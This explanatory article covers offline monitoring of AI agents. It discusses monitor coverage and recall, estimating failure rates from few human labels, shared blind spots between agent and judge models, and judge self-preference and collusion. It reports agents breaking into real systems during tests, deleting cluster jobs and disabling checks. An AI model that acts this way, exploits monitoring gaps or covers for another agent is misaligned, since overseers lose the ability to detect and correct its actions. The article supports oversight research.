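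The summary says that the coverage of Anthropic's monitors ranges from 100% for one kind of agent traffic to 0.02% for miscellaneous traffic. Coverage limits what even a good monitor can catch. A monitor that reads a quarter of the runs and flags 80% of the faulty ones among them catches 20% of all faulty runs. At 0.2% coverage, it catches 0.16%. ai.rud.is notes that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred on traffic with 0.2% coverage.

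In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many jobs from a computing cluster, and Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Low coverage matters less if the aim is to learn whether an agent ever does a certain thing. Anthropic argues in its April report that a model that misbehaved once would probably do so several times, so a monitor would have several chances to catch it. With a 20% chance of catching each occurrence, a monitor has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. With a 0.16% chance, there would have to be more than 400 occurrences before the monitor was more likely than not to catch one. Anthropic applies the argument only to harm it can recover from, because these monitors read a run after the agent has acted.

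The largest published search is also Anthropic's. In July 2026 the company disclosed that, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it had found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It later discovered a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that it had missed when gathering relevant ones to scan.

The company then gathered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. At 30 minutes each, those would have taken people 4.6 million hours to read. Claude reviewed them instead. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

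The second search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. The four weren't a random sample, since earlier searches had found them and the investigators already knew what they looked like. Even if they had been, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than about 47% of such incidents. The breadth of the second search is better evidence, because it greatly reduced the risk of overlooking a whole set of transcripts again.

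### Comparing a monitor with employees' reports

OpenAI also compared its monitor with reports from its staff. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as incidents they hadn't reported. This doesn't show that the monitor's recall is 100%, because employees don't report a random sample of faults. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that the result means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

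Suppose 100 runs are faulty. In 30 of them the agent does something blatant, such as deleting the file an employee is working on, and in 70 it does something subtle, such as disabling a check. The monitor flags all 30 blatant cases and 14 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 44%. Employees report 12 cases, all blatant. The monitor flagged all 12, so its recall on the reported cases is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the monitor had missed every subtle case.

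The same score on 12 randomly chosen faulty runs would be strong evidence, because a monitor with 44% recall would flag all 12 less than once in 10,000 tries. The incidents that only OpenAI's monitor flagged show that it adds to employees' reports, but they don't show how many faults both missed.

### What companies should disclose

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well this monitoring works from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and it knows of no other company that has published anything about it. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. GovAI recommends that companies:

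- report what share of their models' output they monitor, for each type of use;
- report what share of synthetic attacks the whole pipeline sends to human review;
- report what share of those the reviewers then escalate;
- report how much time passes between an attack and its detection;
- make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the shares are otherwise uninformative.

Anthropic's August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, covers the monitored share in some detail. GovAI's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flagged attacks make it through the later filters to a person.

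A monitor's detection rate could be much higher than the share of attacks the whole pipeline catches. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, a filter passes on 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive. The pipeline then catches 57% of the attacks, or 28% if the monitor covers only half of the traffic. If a company in the latter position published only the accurate 90% figure, readers would probably think it caught about three times as many attacks as it did.

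In its April report, Anthropic assesses the later stages partly by judgement. The company's "best guess" is that the monitor catches a high share of most kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents. It says it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour.

Slow detection matters because people can undo some kinds of damage only if they act quickly. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, and the company identified it in August.

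Synthetic attacks suit GovAI's main concern, deliberate sabotage, which may be so rare that people could read random runs for years without finding a case. Such tests are less suited to ordinary faults such as the disabled check, because the people who write them can include only faults they have thought of. For ordinary faults, a company could also publish how many unflagged runs people read and how many faults they found. If reviewers had read 122 unflagged runs and found no faults, outsiders could calculate the 2.4% limit from those two numbers without seeing the trajectories.

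## Estimating failure rates from few human labels

People can set an upper limit on the failure rate by reading 122 unflagged runs and finding no fault. A company that wants to publish the actual rate needs an estimate, and the share of runs flagged is a poor one. In the example of 10,000 runs, the monitor flags 2.78%, although only 1% are faulty. People could ignore the monitor and label a random sample, but that would discard the monitor's 10,000 verdicts, which carry some information.

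### Subtracting the judge's average error

The method is easier to follow with an agent that fails more often. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 runs and marks 18% of them as failures. People then label another 200 randomly chosen runs, which the judge also reads.

| | People: faulty | People: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faulty | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Judge: sound | 4 | 158 | 162 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

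On these 200 runs, the judge's failure rate is 19% and the human one is 12%, so the judge overstates the rate by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from the 18% gives an estimate of 11%:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled runs − (judge's average − human average on labelled runs)

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) traces an essentially equivalent method to 2018. The judge's bias cancels because it is the same, on average, in both sets of runs. This works however bad the judge is, but only if the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being evaluated. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* covers what to do when they aren't, for instance because the outputs people rated in a laboratory differ from those in real use.

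Human labels for one agent don't correct the judge's verdicts on another. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for a multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 is right 84% of the time. They scored Claude Sonnet and hypothetical improved versions of it against this key. The ranking came out backwards, because an improved version's correct answer was marked wrong whenever GPT-4 had answered incorrectly.

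The labellers' mistakes also carry over into the estimate. If people overlook a fifth of all faults, the method estimates only the rate of faults they notice.

### Weighting the judge's verdicts

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The 200 human labels alone give a failure rate of 12%, with a standard error (roughly the typical distance from the truth) of 2.3 points. The corrected estimate of 11% has the same standard error. The 10,000 verdicts add no precision, because the 200 labels don't measure this judge's error any more precisely than they measure the failure rate itself.

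The remedy is to rely on the judge only partly:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled runs − judge's average on labelled runs)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. When there are many verdicts, the best λ is the fault rate among runs the judge failed minus the fault rate among runs it passed. Here that is 20/38 − 4/162, or about 0.5. The judge failed 19% of the labelled runs and 18% of the others, which suggests the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too many faulty runs. The formula therefore lowers the estimate from human labels by half a percentage point, to 11.5%, and the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

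The gain depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. With plentiful verdicts, each random human label is worth up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a judge. A correlation of 0.7 makes a label worth about 2, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth about 5. In the example the correlation is 0.61, so each label is worth about 1.6. This is also the multiplier for the job of estimating a failure rate, as long as labelling a run takes the same time either way.

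More verdicts can't raise the gain above this limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method (one that is right on average) does better than the weighted estimate with the same random labels and yes-or-no verdicts. They show that the weighted estimate's error exactly equals the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate given the information in the data.

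High agreement doesn't guarantee a large gain, since a judge that passed everything would agree with people on 88% of these runs but give no information about which ones failed.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these corrections on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the corrections used the human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons. In several cases, the 90% confidence intervals from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true result in 1,000 repetitions. The intervals from the weighted method contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. But the usual formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone, gives narrower intervals of 24 to 26 points, so the judges, which were sometimes barely better than guessing, don't seem to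 have saved any labelling.

### The twice-the-data theorem

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit for judges that are no more accurate than the agent they evaluate. The judge's accuracy here is the share of runs it judges correctly, and the agent's is the share of runs that succeed. For such judges, ρ² can't exceed one half, so no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

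The theorem also assumes that verdicts and labels are yes or no, that people label a random sample, and that the judge is right at least half the time. The method must be unbiased and can't use any prior knowledge of the judge's error rates.

To prove the theorem, Dorner and colleagues write ρ² in terms of the judge's accuracy, the agent's lead over the judge, and the judge's recall, then maximize it over one variable at a time. The maximum occurs when the judge catches every faulty run and is as accurate as the agent. If both have accuracy x, ρ² is (2x − 1)/(2x), which approaches one half as x approaches 1.

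For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are faulty and the judge makes 100 errors. If all the errors are misses, the judge flags nothing and is useless. In the best case, all the errors are false alarms, so the judge flags 200 runs, half of which are faulty. Each human label is then worth 1.8 labels without the judge, because people still have to check how many of the flags are correct.

If a judge makes a quarter as many errors as the agent, each human label could be worth up to eight. In general, the limit is 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many errors as the agent. This limit falls as the agent improves, even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. For a judge that is right 97% of the time, the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when the agent succeeds 80% of the time, but it does when the agent succeeds 99% of the time.

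Savings in practice were smaller. Dorner and colleagues measured them for mostly leading models of 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and for six models on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With a judge's help, one human label was worth less than two labels used alone, often much less, except when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but a label was still worth less than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. If a weaker judge approves every wrong answer because it would make the same mistakes, the limit falls to 1.125.

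### Labelling flagged runs more heavily

The monitor in the 10,000-run example meets the theorem's condition. It misses 20 faulty runs and raises 198 false alarms, so it is right 97.8% of the time, while the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Its verdicts have a correlation of about 0.47 with the truth, so each human label on a randomly chosen run is worth only about 1.3 labels without the monitor.

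The same monitor lets people find 20 times as many faults, because they can go straight to the flagged runs. Of 400 random labels, only about 11 would fall on flagged runs, too few to estimate what share of the flags are correct. Estimation is difficult because faults are rare. If 20% of runs were faulty, a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate would make each random label worth three labels used without a monitor.

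People can instead label a stratified sample of flagged and unflagged runs, as they would to measure the monitor's recall, and weight the results:

estimate = 2.78% × fault rate among flagged runs + 97.22% × fault rate among unflagged runs

The error is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its fault rate. The flagged runs are only 2.8% of the total, but they should get about 22% of the labels because 29% of them have faults, compared with 0.2% of the others, so the outcome of each flagged run is much less certain. Of 400 labels, 89 should go to flagged runs and 311 to unflagged ones. Each label then adds as much precision as about 3.1 labels on runs chosen at random from the whole set.

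The table compares the methods in this example, assuming plentiful verdicts. It includes a correction through the monitor's error rates, which works differently.

| Method | Worth of one label | Labels needed to match 400 random labels without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, no monitor | 1 | 400 |
| Correction through estimated error rates | 0.3 | about 1,400 |
| Subtracting the monitor's average error | 0.5 | about 870 |
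| Weighted version of the same | 1.3 | about 310 |
| Flagged runs labelled more heavily | 3.1 | about 130 |

A value of 3.1 doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only labels drawn uniformly at random. Dorner and colleagues mention stratified sampling as a possible way round this limit and tested it with the 57 subjects of MMLU as groups. Within a subject, the judge rarely more than doubled the value of a label. In the 10,000-run example, the groups are the monitor's own verdicts. Every run in a group has the same verdict, so the verdict gives no further information within a group, and the whole gain comes from how people choose which runs to label.

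Estimating the failure rate and finding faults call for different splits of human labels between flagged and unflagged runs. If people read all 278 flagged runs and 122 unflagged ones, they find 80 of the faulty runs, but each label is worth only about 1.6 labels for the estimate, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs, and people read only 122 of those.

Rare faults also make the usual margins of error unreliable. About half the time, none of the 311 unflagged runs would be faulty. The standard formula would then put the number of missed faults at exactly zero and give a margin that is far too narrow, because finding no faults in 311 runs is compatible with up to about 93 missed faults. In that case, the company should report an estimate of about 0.8% and add that missed faults could raise it by up to 0.9 percentage points.

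### Using known limits on the judge's errors

A team that knows its monitor's recall and false-alarm rate can work backwards from the flags:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, that is (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the team knew both rates exactly, the flags alone would give an estimate as precise as one from about 2,200 random human labels. Normally the team has to estimate both rates from its labels, which adds so much uncertainty that it would do better to ignore the monitor, as the table shows. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any imperfect judge, this correction is less precise in large samples than subtracting the average error.

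Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relation to test whether a failure rate is below a given limit. Their test allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so it becomes stricter when there are few human labels. They also derive the condition under which a sound agent is more likely to pass with the judge than with human labels alone. The monitor in the example doesn't meet this condition for a limit of 2%. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare, and that a team should use separate labels for choosing its judge and for running the test.

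The "oracle gap" is the difference between knowing the error rates and estimating them. Partial knowledge of those rates can narrow it. In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the combination of failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate that best explains the labels and verdicts, within limits that the team believes, such as a recall between 75% and 85%. These limits might come from earlier calibration experiments, past evaluations or a model's documentation.

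In simulations where the limits contained the true rates, this method was clearly more accurate than the weighted estimate. Wrong limits can remove that advantage. In a test with 50 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, tight but misplaced limits made the method at least as inaccurate as the weighted estimate, while looser ones did less harm. More data doesn't fix this, because adding labels reduces random error but not the bias from a wrong limit.

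Shen and colleagues also derived limits from the human labels, which requires no outside knowledge. On real data, with Llama models as judges, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having 10% more labels. Adding stratification raised the reduction to more than 30% in one test with few labels. Their theory doesn't cover using the same labels for both the limits and the estimate, although doing so worked well in their experiments.

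Limits on a judge's recall and false-alarm rate that come from outside sources have to hold for the runs the team is now judging. This is hard to ensure, since Mohl and colleagues found that the same judge's performance varied widely from one test to another. When failures are rare, the limits on the false-alarm rate also have to be extremely tight. At a failure rate of 1%, a small error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimated failure rate 99 times as much as an equal error in recall.

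Suppose the team knows that the monitor's recall is 80% and that its false-alarm rate is between 1% and 3%. If the monitor flags 2.78% of runs, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.3%. If a fifth of the runs were faulty, the team could use the same information to estimate the failure rate at between 19% and 21%. To estimate a 1% failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the team would need to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.08 points. That would take about 118,000 labelled sound runs, three times as many labels as measuring the failure rate directly.

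## Testing whether the judge misses what the agent misses

A judge's error rates also depend on which agent's work it reviews. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant faults, such as crashes, and 30% of subtle ones, such as disabled checks. If 80% of an agent's faults are blatant, the judge's recall is 82%. If a better version of the agent rarely crashes and 80% of its faults are subtle, the same judge's recall falls to 43%.

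*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured such differences with 35 coding agents that had tried to repair the same 250 software bugs. Tests had already shown which repairs worked. For the typical agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each passed about 66% of the failed repairs, and GPT-6 Sol passed 40%. The share of failures that GPT-6 Sol caught ranged from 98% for one agent to 31% for another. All three judges tended to pass more failures from more capable agents, even when Li compared failed repairs of the same bug.

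The judges were given only the bug report and the repair, so they might have done better with access to the rest of the code. Some of the "failed" repairs may also have been sound. Another model, with access to the official fix, disagreed with the test result for 23% of a sample of failures that most judges had passed. But its disagreement rate was no higher for capable agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

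A team therefore can't safely reuse a judge's error rates measured on an older agent. When Li corrected each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically and recommends that people audit a random sample of the new agent's runs.

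### Sources of shared blind spots

A shared blind spot is a kind of fault that the agent commits and the judge misses for the same reasons. One possible cause is shared training data. If both models learned from code where programmers routinely switch off failing checks, both may treat step 61 of the billing run as normal.

Models from the same company are often even more similar, because the company trains them with the same methods and examples. Models from different companies can also be related, since developers train models on other models' output. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from six families. The more closely a judge's errors matched another model's, the more it tended to approve that model's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5.

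Models can also share a misconception. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. About half of these errors were false reports of a contradiction, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictory.

Finally, the judge may miss an error because it lacks evidence the agent had. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that read three passages and wrongly replied that they didn't give the cost of adding a floor to a house. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the error once it could read the passages. In a larger test, three judges with very different prices had balanced accuracies of 57% to 59% without the source text and 78% to 80% with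 it.

Some apparent blind spots are problems that the judge detected but the review system failed to report. *Catching One in Five* studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality check flagged none, but people confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, but filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had no suitable category. The final quality check also ignored the judge's scores, so replacing the judge with another company's model would not have helped.

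### Two judges that each miss 20% of faults

A second judge is worth adding only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Let φ (phi) be the correlation between two judges' misses on faulty runs. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. If each judge misses 20%, the share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 + φ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16φ

| φ | Faults that both judges miss | Reduction in missed faults from adding the second judge |
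|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

When a second judge tends to miss the same faults as the first, it finds fewer new ones but adds almost as much reading. In the example of 10,000 runs, 100 of them faulty, suppose both judges have a false-alarm rate of 2% and people read every run that either one flags. If the false alarms are independent, the second judge adds 194 sound runs. If the judges' misses are correlated at φ = 0.5, it also adds 8 faulty runs, so people spend about 101 more hours to find 8 more faults. With independent misses, they would find 16 more faults in about 105 more hours. In both cases, the total reading time exceeds the 200-hour budget.

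### How similar models' errors are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is 0.42. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while a comparison of only whether each model was right would count them as an agreement.

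Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. The judges had no answer key, and each gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges, even after correcting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

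They also compared 130 models on two tests and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this. But the work covers only multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and it can't show that similarity causes the generous marks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. The rates were higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so even models that err independently would agree more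 often than random choice predicts. Kuai and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was, and still found significant dependence between models' errors.

Suppose an agent and a judge each answer 10% of questions wrong, and the judge checks the agent's answers against its own. If their errors were unrelated, the judge would be wrong on 10% of the questions the agent got wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be wrong on 55% of them. If 60% of the judge's wrong answers to those questions matched the agent's, the judge would pass 33% of the agent's errors, even though it still answers 90% of all questions correctly.

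Current models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

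Part of such a correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, two judges that made independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs would appear wrong about 8% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues report that added label errors barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but those judges are wrong so often that a few bad labels have little effect. Bad labels could also account for some of the increase in similarity as capability rises.

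### Panels of judges

With more than two judges, researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models had a φ of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were also worth about 2.6 votes. Its correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so another company's model added more than another prompt did.

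Models in a large panel can all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. In Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of 330 maths problems, compared with a predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more diverse. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The small models were right on only about 66% of the pairs. If a monitor sent people every run that any judge flagged, judges that weak would probably add many false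 alarms.

Using different judges helps most when they err in opposite directions. Li had four judges review customer-service conversations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three were too lenient towards Claude's failures. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations, often because Claude had called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the rules forbade but the official scoring ignored. When Li required three of the four judges to approve a conversation, the panel measured the gap between the two agents to within 3 percentage points. On the code repairs, the judges erred in the same direction, and a majority vote was no better than the average single judge.

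### Four tests and their cost

The test that takes the least reviewer time reuses existing human labels. If people have already labelled 100 faulty runs, a judge from another developer can read the same runs with no further human review. Suppose each judge misses 20 faults and both miss 12 of the same ones. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.5, and the second judge has caught 8 of the first one's 20 misses, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 19% to 64%, so even 100 faults give only a rough answer. Without existing labels, finding 100 faults by reading runs at random takes about 500 hours if one run in ten is faulty, and 5,000 hours if one in a hundred is.

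The labelled faults have to come from both flagged and unflagged runs, and they include only what people noticed. To see whether the judge does worse on this agent in particular, the team should also compare the judge's recall on this agent's failures with its recall on other agents' failures at the same tasks.

Li tested this with 1,106 expert-labelled trajectories of web agents. All 15 automatic evaluators passed more of the failed trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, than from the other agents. The effect of the judge and agent sharing a developer was mixed. One Claude-based judge was more lenient towards Claude's failures than towards other agents' failures, but a Llama-based judge was stricter towards Llama's. A difference in developer is therefore weak evidence that the judge and agent have different blind spots.

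A team can plant faults when it has too few real ones. *BabelJudge* (2026) starts from correct trajectories and damages them, for instance by inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist or changing the values the agent passes to a real one. For the billing agent, a team could also plant disabled checks, test results the agent never obtained and changes to the wrong customer's account. If a person needs 30 minutes to confirm that the original run is sound and 15 minutes to plant and check a fault, 100 planted runs take 75 hours. The team should report recall separately for each kind of fault. A judge that catches all 25 planted faults of one kind could still miss up to 11% of faults of that kind in general.

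The judge must also read the undamaged originals. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in runs from a simulated support desk and gave a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't detect them, but its recall on them was 34% to 76%. It flagged the undamaged runs exactly as often, so subtracting that rate from its recall left zero. When Mohammadi instead told the same model to check each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 sound runs.

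Planted faults, like synthetic attacks, include only what somebody has thought of. If a language model invents them, it may leave out the same kinds of fault that the agent and the judge miss.

People can look for unforeseen faults by reading runs that every judge passed. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they agreed. People's errors are probably less similar than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, although the models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

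This reading is practical only if faults are common. In the 10,000-run example, two judges with φ = 0.5 leave 12 faulty runs among the 9,520 or so that both pass. People would have to read about 2,100 of the passed runs, taking about 1,050 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty run. If a fifth of all runs were faulty, reading about 100 passed runs, or 50 hours of work, would be enough. If faults are rare, a team could concentrate on the runs where an error would do the most harm, but it would then learn little about the rest. The test also can't reveal faults that people overlook.

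In the fourth test, the team gives the judge tools or outside evidence and has it re-examine the faults it missed. If it now catches them, it probably lacked evidence. If it still misses them, it may share a misconception with the agent, or the new evidence may be irrelevant. With 20 missed faults, checking the judge's new explanations might take a person ten hours, plus the time to connect the tools. The team should also include sound runs to check whether the judge is just flagging more of everything.

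The evidence has to be independent of the agent's work. Rerunning the 212 tests in the billing example would confirm the agent's report, because the disabled check would stay disabled. Comparing the new invoices with the orders would expose the fault. Giving the judge more material can also make it less precise. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article.

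### When checking is easier than doing

A judge may still catch errors that its own model family makes, because verifying work can be easier than producing it. A solved sudoku takes seconds to verify, and finding one disabled check takes far less skill than repairing a billing program.

OpenAI's experience with code supports this. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that uses the same underlying model as Codex, the company's coding agent. The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. It caught many known bugs even when it used a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. It found more serious problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole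 code base and run the code.

However, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in people's code. The known bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed, so a bug that every version of the model overlooks would not be among them. The experiment therefore shows that the model can catch some of its own errors, but it can't measure how many bugs every version misses.

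In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from using a judge as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the solver's overall accuracy. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

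Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 showed signs of checking its work in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The type of problem also mattered, with judges helping most on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles, and least on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A judge can check a sudoku by applying its rules, but it has to know a fact to check it. The billing repair involves both kinds of checking. A judge from the agent's own family could well notice that step 61 turned off a check, if its rubric covers disabled checks. But if both models wrongly believe that a customer with two addresses should receive two full invoices, the judge may agree that the check was a nuisance.

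## Checking for assistants that favour or protect the agent

A judge that shares the agent's misconceptions will mistake the billing run for correct work and pass it. A judge could also pass the run because of which agent produced it, and this can happen in three ways.

With self-preference, the judge favours text that resembles its own. It might approve the repair because the agent explains it as the judge would. With self-attribution bias, the judge is lenient on work it takes to be its own. If the engineer asks the agent in the same session how risky its repair was, the agent may rate disabling the check as less risky than if someone else had done it. With collusion, the judge recognises that the agent disabled the check and deliberately leaves this out of its report.

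Researchers have measured self-preference and self-attribution bias in many models on ordinary tasks such as repairing code, but they have seen models knowingly protect other models only in invented scenarios.

### A preference for its own output

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that a strong model may choose its own answer simply because it is the best one, but that would not explain a preference for worse work.

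Earlier research has examined why models prefer their own text. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to its preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, which includes their own. If familiarity is the main cause, hiding the agent's name from the judge won't help.

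Self-preference varies between models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured its own work when quality was a matter of opinion, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference.

A team can look for self-preference by having judge models from two developers read the same runs. Suppose a Claude agent and a GPT agent each attempt 400 tasks. A Claude judge passes 80% of the Claude agent's runs and 70% of the GPT agent's, while a GPT judge passes 74% and 76%. The judges then disagree on at least 48 of the 800 runs, and people could read that many in 24 hours to find out which judge is wrong. A shared blind spot could produce the same pattern, so the team should also have a third model reword the agents' explanations without changing their actions. If the verdicts change with the wording, the judge is responding to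 style.

Self-preference probably matters more when comparing agents than when looking for a specific fault, because whether the agent disabled a check doesn't depend on how well it writes.

### Leniency in the same conversation

Khullar and colleagues tested self-attribution bias by having models rate the same action in different contexts. The baseline presented the action in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other versions, the model rated the action either in a follow-up to its own earlier message or in the same response that produced it.

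In one experiment, models repaired software bugs and rated their repairs out of 10, and tests showed which repairs worked. A randomly chosen working repair got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one 99% of the time when models rated their repairs in a new conversation, 92% when they did so in a follow-up, and 89% when they did so in the same response as the repair.

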